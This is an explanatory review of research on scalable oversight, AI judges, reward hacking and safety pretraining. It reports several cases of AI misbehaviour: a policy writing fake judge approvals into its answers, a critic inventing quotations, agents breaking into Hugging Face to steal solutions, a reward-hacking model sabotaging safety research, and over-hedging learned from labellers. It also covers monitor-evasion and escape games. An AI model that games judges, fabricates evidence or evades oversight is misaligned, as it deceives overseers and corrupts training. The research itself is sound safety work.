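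Debate modestly improves the accuracy of human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Consultancy didn't help.

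The AI judges started out much more accurate. With debate, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers claims about COVID-19 and reports a gain of 6.9% for people. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people.

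*SLMJury* (2026) reports that when small models debated as judges, no debate was more accurate than its strongest member alone. The best panel of three voting judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

### Oversight across a measured gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it:

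- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden enemy.
- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the correct side.
- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a malicious flaw that the opponent has hidden in a working program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

The study uses Elo ratings, as the story experiment did, but for two different things. A model's general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots, so a 400-point gap means that they would be expected to prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time. Each model also has separate ratings for how well it plays each role in each game. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the game ratings:

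1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's game rating − overseer's game rating) / 400))

Engels and colleagues fitted lines that relate the game ratings to the general ones. In the simplest case, an overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same general rating, and each extra point in a model's general rating adds one point to its game rating. The overseer's chance then falls to 36% when the opponent's general rating is 100 points higher, 24% when it is 200 points higher and 9% when it is 400 points higher. But overseers can do much better with the same gap if the game favours them, or if extra general ability helps them more than it helps their opponents.

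A developer can also try to close a large capability gap in stages, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose a game favours overseers by 400 points when the two models are equally capable. If the overseen model is 400 points more capable, that advantage disappears and the overseer wins 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal stages, the chance that all succeed falls to 56%, because each additional stage is another chance to fail.

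The published success rates for a general gap of 400 points assume the best number of stages for each game:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge who guessed would succeed 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimated rates generally fall as the gap grows, with Debate levelling off near 50%. These results support Dearnaley's view that a large gap is dangerous, and all the rates are far too low for a system that could cause serious harm.

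The trends behind the estimates are less one-sided. In Debate, judges improved with general ability, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from general ability than auditors did, which seems to fit McAleer's prediction, but they gained mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by more capable models were no more likely to fool the auditor.

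Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of general intelligence. They also assume that success at one stage doesn't affect the next, although a subtly flawed model approved early on could corrupt every later stage. And they prompted the models to act as opponents rather than training them to. An opponent trained for thousands of rounds against one overseer might win far more often.

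### When the verdict becomes the reward

The studies so far did not train any model on a judge's verdicts, so they measure a judge's accuracy only on outputs that were not optimised to score well with it. The judge may be less accurate once a policy trains against it, as with the story judges that agreed more often with the gold judge but produced worse policies when used for training.

The difference appears even when the scorer is only used to select a model's outputs, not to train the model. In an informal best-of-n experiment, a language model that was weak at mathematics wrote many solutions to a set of problems. The experimenter trained a classifier on about 15,000 pairs of these solutions to tell those with correct final answers from those with wrong ones, then used it to pick the best of n solutions to new problems. As n grew, the share of picked solutions that were correct often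 rose and then fell, as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n runs.

A second version simulated a scorer that mostly imitated the weak judge but slightly favored wrong solutions. Its score was (1 − ε) × weak rating − ε × strong rating, where the strong rating came from a better model or the correct answers. Suppose the weak judge rates a correct solution 0.900 and a wrong one 0.899, and the strong ratings are 1 and 0. With ε at 0.01, the correct solution scores 0.881 and the wrong one 0.890, so the scorer picks the wrong one, even though the weak judge rates it only 0.001 lower. In the experiment, correctness could fall a long way before the weak judge's ratings dropped. This is a constructed worst case, and best-of-n selection doesn't reproduce the dynamics of training. But it shows that when a weak judge rates correct and wrong solutions almost equally, a system that can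 tell them apart can favor the wrong ones with little effect on the judge's ratings.

Debate may reduce this problem by giving the judge a reason to reject answers it would otherwise favour. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used best-of-n as a low-compute stand-in for debate training. Choosing from ten samples raised accuracy by 20–40%, but was also enough to exploit the judge in some cases. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tested agents that show a judge small parts of an image and argue about what it depicts. As the agents grew more capable, the same fixed judge became less accurate with a single agent but held steady with two opposing agents. Yet debate barely outperformed an ensemble of the same judge looking at random parts of the image.

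Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind then ran the experiment with full reinforcement learning in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, it also read a critique, and a single model learned to write both the solutions and the critiques. If a fraction r of the judge's votes went to the solution, the model received a reward of r as solver and 1 − r as critic.

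| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge could solve 66.7% of these problems, and the policy started slightly below that level. Training with the judge alone raised the policy above 66.7%, so a model can surpass the scorer that trains it.

With the weak judge alone, though, the improvement did not last, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The policy began adding remarks to its solutions written as if by the judge or a critic, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer without the correct answers could not have known when to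 stop training.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges working from instructions alone were easy to exploit in reinforcement learning on school arithmetic problems, and that the hacks were ordinary wrong solutions.

In the DeepMind experiment, the critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak. The judge and the difference in model size were the same with and without the critic, so model size can't explain why only the version without the critic broke down. Dearnaley could fairly answer that a judge with a critic is a more capable scorer than the judge alone. If so, his second premise has to apply to the whole scoring system, and the policy itself can supply part of that system's ability.

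The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also makes subtle errors harder to explain. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. According to the DeepMind team, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues improved the solver's accuracy, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

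The judge's ability still mattered. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it replied and limited its replies to under 50 words, the policy exploited it sooner. Letting the solver answer the critic then nearly restored the accuracy the policy had achieved with the normal judge and a single critique. But the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often accepted its claims.

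A further test suggests why honest criticism is hard to train. Critics given the correct answers during training quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but were slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the truth. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so even after finding a mistake in the reasoning, it might still have to solve the problem itself.

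These results support McAleer's view when a fixed monitor works alone and its verdict is the reward. More generally, rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide what the monitor would flag. Brown's view is better supported when the monitor has help finding faults that it can then confirm.

Kenton and colleagues don't know whether the benefit extends to tasks without checkable answers, where they expect flattering or plausible arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones. If a critic said the career advice ignored the cost of tuition, a weak judge could confirm this by reading the advice. But the judge would have no way to check a claim that, in ten years, the person would regret becoming a nurse.

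## The cost of a stronger scorer and ways to avoid it

A developer who doubts that a weak judge will remain reliable, even with a critic, could look for the far more capable scorer that Dearnaley thinks safety requires. If that scorer has to be larger, the developer must build it and then run it on every output. Developers can often afford to run a larger scorer, but they can't afford to build one for the most capable model, so people have looked for ways to strengthen a scorer without enlarging it.

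### What a larger scorer adds to each training step

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from a token takes about six, because working out the gradients costs twice as much as the ordinary pass. Suppose a policy with N parameters writes outputs with T tokens in total, and training uses each output once. The costs are:

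1. 2NT operations to write the outputs
2. 2NT to run the starting policy over the same tokens, which gives the old probabilities for the KL penalty
3. 6NT to update the weights

That brings the total compute to 10NT before scoring. A reward model with s times as many parameters as the policy adds 2sNT if it reads each output once and returns a number. One the same size as the policy therefore adds a fifth to the total, and one ten times larger adds 20NT, which triples it.

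A judge that reasons in text also processes the tokens it writes. If it writes w tokens for each token it reads, the compute for one verdict is 2s(1 + w)NT. The table assumes that the judge reads a 500-token output and writes a 2,000-token verdict, so w is 4.

| Scorer | Scoring cost | Total, as a multiple of 10NT |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, reads only | 2NT | 1.2 |
| Ten times larger, reads only | 20NT | 3 |
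| Same size, writes its reasoning | 10NT | 2 |
| Ten times larger, writes its reasoning | 100NT | 11 |
| Same size, writes 32 separate verdicts | 320NT | 33 |

These figures leave out the prompt and the extra work that long texts require, among other things. They also measure operations rather than time. A model has to write its tokens one after another but can read a whole output at once, so a scorer that only reads takes less time than its share of the operations suggests. For long agent runs, a judge's reasoning adds relatively little computation. If an agent produces 100,000 tokens and the judge writes 2,000, w is 0.02.

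### What it costs to build one

Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Developers usually increase the data along with the parameters. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the total about 120N² operations, so a model ten times larger takes 100 times the compute.

Suppose the policy has 100 billion parameters and takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain. A reinforcement learning run in which it writes 100 billion tokens takes another 10²³. A scorer ten times larger could read all of those tokens using 2 × 10²³ operations, but pretraining that scorer takes 1.2 × 10²⁶, or 600 times as many.

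Once the scorer exists, it is the developer's most capable model, and customers will want to use it. Training it by the same rule would require a scorer with 10 trillion parameters, which would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations to train. Wherever the developer stops, the largest model has no larger scorer. This is the economic version of Dearnaley's third premise, that nobody can build a rater much smarter than the most capable learner.

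A developer could avoid using a scorer weaker than the policy by keeping its largest model as the scorer and never training it as a policy. If the scorer must have s times as many parameters as the policy, the policy gets only 1/(1 + s²) of the pretraining budget. When s is 10, that is about 1%, enough to train a model a tenth the size of one trained with the whole budget. A competitor that ignored this rule could sell the larger model.

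A stronger scorer costs much less when the model being trained is behind the frontier. A company that already has a large model can use it to score a smaller one and pay only to run it.

### A 6-billion-parameter scorer for a 175-billion-parameter policy

OpenAI did the opposite of what Dearnaley recommends when it trained InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. The largest policy was about 29 times the size of its scorer.

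OpenAI had tried reward models with 175 billion parameters. They could potentially predict the labellers' choices better, but their training was less stable, which was a problem because OpenAI also used the reward model as the starting point for a value network, which estimates during an answer how much reward it will eventually earn. The large versions would also have needed much more compute. By the arithmetic above, the reward model would have added 2NT and a value network of the same size about 8NT, because it is also trained, so together they would have roughly doubled the 10NT. In preliminary experiments, the small reward models produced equally strong policies.

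Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. People who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. The final training run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

This is strong evidence against requiring a larger scorer for every kind of training. It is weaker evidence about the cases that worry Dearnaley, because the training was light. The policy wrote 256,000 single replies under a KL penalty, and it had no tools it could use to tamper with anything.

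InstructGPT also learned to hedge too much, which a larger scorer would probably not have prevented. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. OpenAI had told its labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters. It suspects that they preferred hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference from them.

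### More computing for each verdict

A developer can use more compute for each verdict instead of making the judge larger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* with DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. For each prompt, the judge first writes principles that a good answer should satisfy. It then criticises the candidate answers against those principles and scores each from 1 to 10.

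To train the judge, DeepSeek first sampled many critiques and fine-tuned the judge on those that led to the right verdict, leaving out questions it always got right. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge picked the best answer and −1 when it did not. To get a more reliable verdict, the software samples several critiques, shuffling the order of the answers each time, and adds up the scores. A second model, the meta reward model, can read the critiques and discard the worse half before the scores are added.

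| Number of verdicts | Average over the test sets | With the meta reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

With 32 verdicts and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM beat GPT-4o (71.3) and a 340-billion-parameter reward model (70.5). On one of the test sets, 32 verdicts without the meta reward model were about as accurate as one verdict from a 671-billion-parameter judge.

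The saving is smaller than this comparison suggests. Thirty-two passes through a 27-billion-parameter model take as much work per token as one pass through 864 billion parameters, which is more than the larger model's full 671 billion. The larger model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only about 37 billion of its parameters per token. Repeated verdicts let DeepSeek avoid pretraining a larger judge, but each combined verdict took over 20 times as many operations as a single verdict from the larger model.

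Voting also has a statistical limit, because it reduces random mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely. If a judge picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent from one verdict to the next, a majority of nine verdicts is right 90% of the time. But on a pair where the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time. This may help explain why taking the majority of five verdicts made one of the judges tested by Zhao and colleagues accept empty answers more often.

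Combining 32 verdicts removed about 10% of DeepSeek-GRM's errors, or 15% with the meta model. It would have removed nearly all of them if DeepSeek-GRM had been better than chance on every question and its mistakes had been independent. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the test sets' labels. Part of the gain only made up for a loss from random sampling, since a single verdict written with the most likely token at every step scored 69.9.

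A judge's criteria seem to matter more than how long it reasons. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model was right 59.1% of the time. It reached 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% when Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. That filter requires knowing the right answers, so the last result shows how much good criteria help but not how to find them. On a sample of 300 test items, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did worse than a fine-tuned judge with 236 billion parameters.

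Liu and colleagues left training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work, partly because a judge that generates text is much slower than an ordinary reward model. DeepSeek has since trained DeepSeek-V3.2 with an AI judge, so the slower speed isn't prohibitive. The tests still can't show whether the extra accuracy persists when a policy is optimised against the judge. In Raychev and colleagues' story experiment, policies trained with the more accurate judges were usually worse.

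The extra computing can also go into training the scorer. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, describe POLAR, a method that gives a small scorer a pretraining task of its own:

1. Many different language models answer the same prompts. The scorer learns to give a high score to two answers from the same model and a lower one to answers from different models. This needs no human judgement.
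2. People rank three answers to a prompt. The scorer learns that the second-best answer resembles the best one more closely than the worst does.
3. During reinforcement learning, the scorer compares each of the policy's answers with a reference answer and rewards similarity.

A POLAR scorer with 7 billion parameters predicted preferences 5.8 points more accurately on average than a scorer with 72 billion. Training with POLAR as the reward raised a 32-billion-parameter policy's average score on 20 benchmarks from 64.5% to 70.5%. The policy was several times larger than its scorer, as in the InstructGPT case, but these tests came three years later and included a policy trained with a modern method.

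This method depends much on the reference answer, which shows the scorer what a good reply to the particular prompt looks like, so the scorer can rely less on its own knowledge. Dou and colleagues allow the references to come from people or from high-performing models. A developer training the most capable model has no better model to supply them, and if the policy already writes better answers than people do, rewarding it for resembling theirs would hold it back. The method is attractive while better references are still available, and it makes reinforcement learning somewhat more like imitation.

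### Many copies of the previous model

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, has a different way to get a rater more capable than the learner. In his scheme, called iterated amplification, the rater is a team made of copies of an earlier model:

1. Developers start with a model weak enough for people to judge directly.
2. To judge an output from its successor, a person splits the question of whether the output is good into smaller questions, and gives each to a copy of the earlier model.
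3. The person combines the answers into a score, and the successor trains on it. A model can later learn to do the splitting and combining too.
4. Copies of the successor then judge the next model.

The team has to be more capable than the single model it judges, but no individual member does. This fits Dearnaley's second premise while avoiding his third. Ten copies that each read the whole output use 20NT of compute, the same as a scorer ten times larger, and require no additional pretraining.

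Suppose a model writes a 300-page technical report. One copy of an earlier model may miss an error on page 212 because it can't attend to everything at once, but 300 copies can each check one page. In a similar OpenAI project, a model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised the summaries, so a person could judge each step without reading the whole book. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites that project as a task with some of the difficulties of overseeing superhuman systems, because people can't easily judge the final summary directly.

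There is little evidence that the full loop works. Christiano and two colleagues tested it in 2018 on small algorithmic problems, where a simple program could do the splitting. Nobody knows how to split many of the questions that matter more. Checking each sentence of the advice about becoming a nurse would not show whether the person should become one. Even in the technical report, page 12 might contradict page 240, and a copy that reads only one page would miss it. Checking every pair of the 300 pages takes 44,850 comparisons.

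The copies also share blind spots. If the first model consistently overrates confident prose, a thousand copies of it will too, and the next model will learn to write that way before becoming a judge itself. In a long chain of models, the risks of failure at each stage add up, as Engels and colleagues calculated. Copies may also help one another in ways the developer did not intend, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

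### Training the scorer against the policy

Developers can keep training the scorer as the policy improves, using each trick the policy discovers as a training example. Zhao and colleagues did one round of this by hand when they added empty answers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data.

The best evidence that the idea works at scale is DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's proof-writing system. DeepSeek retrained its grader on verdicts produced with extra computation, so the grader learned from better judgements than its own first attempts. This works for proofs because a longer search is more likely to find an invalid step. For a letter of condolence, extra checking may only produce more opinions without making the verdict more reliable.

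In slides that Brown presented, McAleer proposes training a grader against a second model, the generator. The grader learns to tell hacking from honest work, while the generator learns to produce examples that fool the grader as badly as possible. The aim is a minimax solution, meaning a grader that does well even against the generator that fools it most. Developers would then use the grader as part of the reward during reinforcement learning and as a monitor once the agent is deployed.

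McAleer argues for spending so much compute on the grader because he doubts that a little alignment training can correct a model after long reinforcement learning. The model might learn to recognise the situations used in the alignment training and behave well only in those. Brown shares that concern, but he thinks more capable agents worsen the familiar problem of reward hacking, whereas McAleer thinks these agents pose a new kind of problem.

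For the contest to work, developers need a way to tell when the generator has fooled the grader. They can check a program's reported speed, for example, by timing it again on a clean machine that the program can't alter. They could train the grader on many tasks with reliable checks like this, but those tasks need a learned grader least. Developers would have to hope that what the grader learned carried over to tasks with no such check. Brown names this reliance on transfer as the method's main limitation.

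Training the scorer and policy together without an outside source of truth can go wrong in two opposite ways. The scorer may find increasingly far-fetched reasons to reject good work, which teaches a coding agent to add too many defensive checks to its programs. Or the two may come to agree, with the scorer writing plausible tests that the policy passes while both overlook part of the task, and the scores would still look good.

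Beren Millidge still favours joint training and suggests that the scorer keep an archive of every hack the policy has tried and test for all of them. To succeed, the policy would then need a hack that no earlier version had used. The policy would have no such archive and would retain only what its weights had absorbed. Developers could also draw at random from several scorers with different training histories, so that the policy never faced the same one for long.

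The attacks on KataGo and on the text classifiers that Canale studied suggest that this makes exploitation harder but still possible. In joint training, the developer at least controls both the policy and the scorer, and can slow the policy's training while the scorer catches up.

### Asking people again

People can supply the ground truth when they can judge the policy's outputs. The developer trains the policy for a while, asks people to compare its latest outputs, retrains the reward model on their choices, and then resumes training the policy. OpenAI described this cycle for InstructGPT, though most of the comparisons were of outputs from policies that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

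Fresh labels help because training makes a successful trick more common. In the chatbot example, a batch of 1,000 replies contains about 10 false assurances at the start and about 600 once the trick has spread. The labellers then see the scorer's worst current mistake repeatedly and can correct it.

Alignment researchers disagree about how far a developer can rely on this. One position is that a reward model in RLHF only has to be right on average about what the current policy writes, and only until the next batch of labels arrives, so it doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. On this view, a reward model with more flaws needs more labels but isn't otherwise dangerous. Those who hold this position also see the trend as favourable, because larger models tend to learn more from each label and companies have commercial reasons to fix a scorer that makes their products worse. The people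 giving the labels must still be hard to fool, which is a separate problem.

Critics accept most of this but doubt that the number of labels will stay manageable. Suppose a scorer overrates replies with various combinations of 20 superficial features. Twenty corrections may be enough if each teaches the scorer to ignore one feature, but it could need over a million if each teaches it only about one exact combination. Ordinary adversarial training also corrects a model on its failures, yet it has left models vulnerable after practical amounts of computing, and it isn't clear why human feedback should do better.

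The sceptics also expect superhuman skills to need much longer training. Early RLHF mostly brought out abilities that the model had already acquired from text, which takes few labels. Teaching a new ability could take so many steps that labellers can't keep up, and the policy would exploit an outdated scorer between batches of labels.

Another disagreement is about whether later labels can correct a policy that has been rewarded for a trick. They can if hacking the reward model merely produces bad answers, but the policy might learn to hide the trick better when corrected. That possibility was speculation at the time of the debate. Anthropic later found that a model that learned to hack coding tests also tried to sabotage safety research, which makes it harder to regard a temporary mistake as harmless.

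One way to reduce that risk is to discard the policy that learned the trick. The developer trains the policy against the current scorer, has people label the results, corrects the scorer, and trains again from the policy's earlier checkpoint. The developer repeats this until people approve of the results. The final policy never receives the faulty reward, but if each stage takes three attempts, training the policy costs three times as much, the same increase as with a reading scorer ten times larger.

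Relabelling doesn't correct a mistake that the labellers share. New labels would have reinforced InstructGPT's excessive hedging, since the labellers favoured it. They also help little with career advice, because nobody will know its results for years.

### Millidge's objection

Millidge thinks all these methods face the same obstacle as any reward model, which is that human labels are limited, while the scorer can rate any number of outputs. For anything ambiguous, the scorer ultimately depends on those labels.

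For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A complete ranking of four answers contains at most 4.6 bits of information and a ranking of nine at most 18.5, so the upper limit for all the rankings together is between 150,000 and 610,000 bits. The policy received 256,000 scores in its one training run and could have received millions more without additional labellers.

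A fixed scorer contains a limited amount of information about what people want, and giving the policy more scores doesn't add to it. Once the policy has learned all of that information, any further gain in score has to come from the scorer's errors. This is a stronger form of Dearnaley's worry because it applies to a scorer of any size. Joint training makes those errors harder to find, but it can't by itself settle whether an unfamiliar and ambiguous action counts as cheating.

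The count leaves out what the scorer learned before training on any labels. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so a label may only have to indicate which of its concepts applies, as Burns and colleagues suggested. Judging may also be easier than producing, so each bit could improve the scorer more than it would improve the policy. Millidge grants both points and expects them to be enough for some time, but not against unlimited optimisation.

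He also doubts that this limit caused the recent failures. Any current language model would have judged breaking into Hugging Face to be wrong if asked, so a scorer didn't need more human labels to recognize that. He says OpenAI's agents faced tasks that were impossible because necessary files were missing. The agents discussed their hacks in fairly plain English, but practically nobody was monitoring them. The check on their answers could not distinguish an honest solution from a stolen one, so the reward did not reflect that the hacks were wrong.

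### Letting the model appeal

An impossible task gives an agent only one way to earn a reward, which makes it an extreme case of the hard problems on which Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited their judges. Millidge therefore proposes that an agent should be able to appeal, either against the task or against the program that scores it:

1. The agent stops work and files a specific complaint with evidence that someone can check, such as a directory listing without the required file. If the instructions are ambiguous, it asks the narrowest question that would settle the matter.
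2. It states the probability that the appeal will succeed.
3. An inexpensive judge decides the clear cases and passes the rest to judges with more computing. A person decides whatever remains.
4. If the appeal succeeds, the developer resets the task or corrects the score, and learns about a fault in the training setup.

The agent's reward for the appeal depends on how accurate its stated probability was. With the Brier score, the penalty is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an appeal has a 30% chance of success, an agent that says 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21, while one that says 100% has an expected penalty of 0.7, so exaggerating the chance of success lowers the agent's expected reward.

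An agent might also stay silent when it should complain. To discourage this, the developer can ask the agent at random moments in other tasks how likely an appeal would be to succeed, and penalise it if it gave a high probability but never filed the appeal. The developer can also plant tasks known to be impossible, though the agent may learn to recognise them.

Millidge presents the scheme as speculation and reports no experiment. An agent that files hopeless appeals and correctly predicts their failure gets a perfect score under the scoring rule, so a developer would have to deduct reward for using the judges' time. The scheme's penalty also depends on whether the judges will uphold an appeal rather than whether it is justified, so a persuasive agent could still exploit them. Even so, appeals address a cause of cheating that a more intelligent scorer doesn't, which is that some tasks are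 impossible and even a perfect judge would fail every honest attempt at them.

The same hierarchy of judges can save compute if the larger judge audits only a sample of outputs. A judge that is ten times larger than the policy and writes out its reasoning uses 100NT of compute to examine every output, but 2NT to audit a random 2%. If a hack gains g points when it goes unnoticed, and every audit of a hack detects it, the penalty must exceed 49g for the hack to lose points on average. Training would still reinforce the hack between audits, so the penalties would have to arrive often enough to outweigh many small rewards. For the most capable model, no judge ten times larger exists, so the audits would have to be done by people, teams of copies of the model, or the same model with more time to think.

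## Aligning a model with curated examples instead

The methods discussed so far keep a scorer in the training loop and try to make it harder to exploit. Dearnaley would instead remove the scorer and have developers teach good behaviour during pretraining. He bases this on his fourth premise, that a model trained on examples that are 99% good should behave well about 99% of the time.

### Labels in place of scores

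The procedure, which machine learning researchers call conditional training, has three steps:

1. Before training, a classifier reads the pretraining text and labels each passage good or bad. Developers can also add new passages that show how a well-behaved AI would act.
2. The model trains on all of the text, labels included, by ordinary next-token prediction. It learns what both kinds of behaviour look like and which label goes with each.
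3. When someone uses the model, the software puts the "good" label at the start of the answer, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that label in training.

The text exists before training starts, and the model can't add to it. A developer can have people check a random sample of the labels, and the error rate they find will hold through the end of training. In the chatbot example, by contrast, the scorer's error rate climbed as the policy shifted towards outputs the scorer misjudged. The labeller can also be slow, and people can help it with difficult passages.

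A pass-or-fail label also limits how much a trick can gain from a labeller's mistake. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the labels perfectly produces output x under the good label with probability

P(x | good) = P(x) × P(good | x) / P(good)

The odds of a trick against an honest reply therefore change only by the ratio of their pass rates. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the odds grow exponentially with the amount by which the scorer overrates the trick. A pass-or-fail labeller can do no worse than pass every trick, however much it likes them. Suppose that it does, and that tricks make up 1% of the data:

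| Share of honest replies that pass | Tricks as a share of output under the good label |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 50.3% |

Dearnaley compares the method to satisficing, which means accepting anything good enough instead of seeking the best. The table shows that the result depends heavily on how strict the standard for "good enough" is. The trick's share of the output barely grows if most honest replies pass, but it rises to more than half if the developer wants outstanding work and passes only one honest reply in 100.

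The formula also depends on the model applying the label correctly in each new situation. Nobody has labelled those situations, so the model has to generalize the meaning of "good" from its labelled examples. A commenter on *The Best Way to Align an LLM* objected that the model might generalize wrongly, which is the inner alignment problem that Dearnaley hoped to have solved.

### The first test, on very small models

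In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this on models with 124 million parameters. They wanted the models to produce less offensive text, leak less personal information, and write Python code that follows a standard style guide. They rated each sentence or line of code with an automatic scorer, then used a threshold to label it good or bad.

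The average toxicity score of the models' text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. The conditionally trained models did about as well as ordinary ones on language tests, though worse on a programming test. Discarding the bad documents also reduced unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it lowered general ability more than any other method. Korbak and colleagues also tried two offline reinforcement learning methods that give higher-scoring passages more weight. These improved behaviour only slightly and reduced ability significantly, which is modest evidence that training with labels works better than training with scores.

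The toxicity classifier was built on a network with 124 million parameters, as many as the model that learned from its labels. So a useful labeller need not be larger than the model, at least for a task as simple as spotting insults. But Korbak and colleagues also used this classifier to measure the results. Any insult it missed would have received a good label in training and counted as harmless in the test, so 0.0011 is a proxy score.

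Conditional training reduced leaks more when it started earlier. Korbak and colleagues also switched models from ordinary pretraining to conditional training for the last half or the last tenth of the data. The leak rate was 0.0013 detected items per character with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half, and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. They then had another language model search for prompts that provoked leaks. The search took ten rounds to push the fully labelled model to the leak rate that a fine-tuned model reached after one. It was still making progress when it ended, so none of the models was safe against a persistent attacker.

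### Safety pretraining and the dispute over its robustness

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a more elaborate version to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text for harm from 0 to 5, taking the higher of two scores, one from a 7-billion-parameter language model and the other from a small classifier. They then changed the training data in several ways:

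- A language model rewrote moderately harmful text so that it explained the dangers.
- The most harmful text became the basis for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and for articles that explain the ethics of the matter.
- Passages rated unsafe received a special warning tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of their length.

A procedure called SafeBeam also uses the tag to steer the finished model. As the model writes, SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations. At each step it discards the half that the model is most likely to follow with the warning tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

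Maini and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded, first after pretraining, then after fine-tuning that included safety examples, and finally after further fine-tuning on harmless school maths problems:

| Model | After pretraining | After safety fine-tuning | After maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
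| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues call the safety-pretrained models highly robust, with "only a marginal increase" in successful attacks after the maths training. A commenter under Dearnaley's post called this misleading. The maths training returned the standard model to 88% of its original attack success rate, the safety-pretrained model to 80%, and the one with SafeBeam to 72%, so all three lost most of the protection added by safety fine-tuning. The commenter added that safety fine-tuning had cut the standard model's rate by a factor of 28, whereas safety pretraining cut it by a factor of only 1.5, or 3.8 with SafeBeam.

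Dearnaley accepted that the wording was debatable and that the final differences mostly reflected different starting points. He still found the results exciting, because the safety-pretrained model with SafeBeam had the lowest rate at every stage.

The figures support the critic about robustness, but they also give developers a reason to care about pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning moved each model back towards the behaviour it had after pretraining, so a developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model should want that behaviour to be good. Putting the tags only in the fine-tuning data worked much less well, and the attack rate was about 30% after the maths training. However, nearly half of the final advantage over standard pretraining came from SafeBeam, which works only if whoever runs the model keeps using it.

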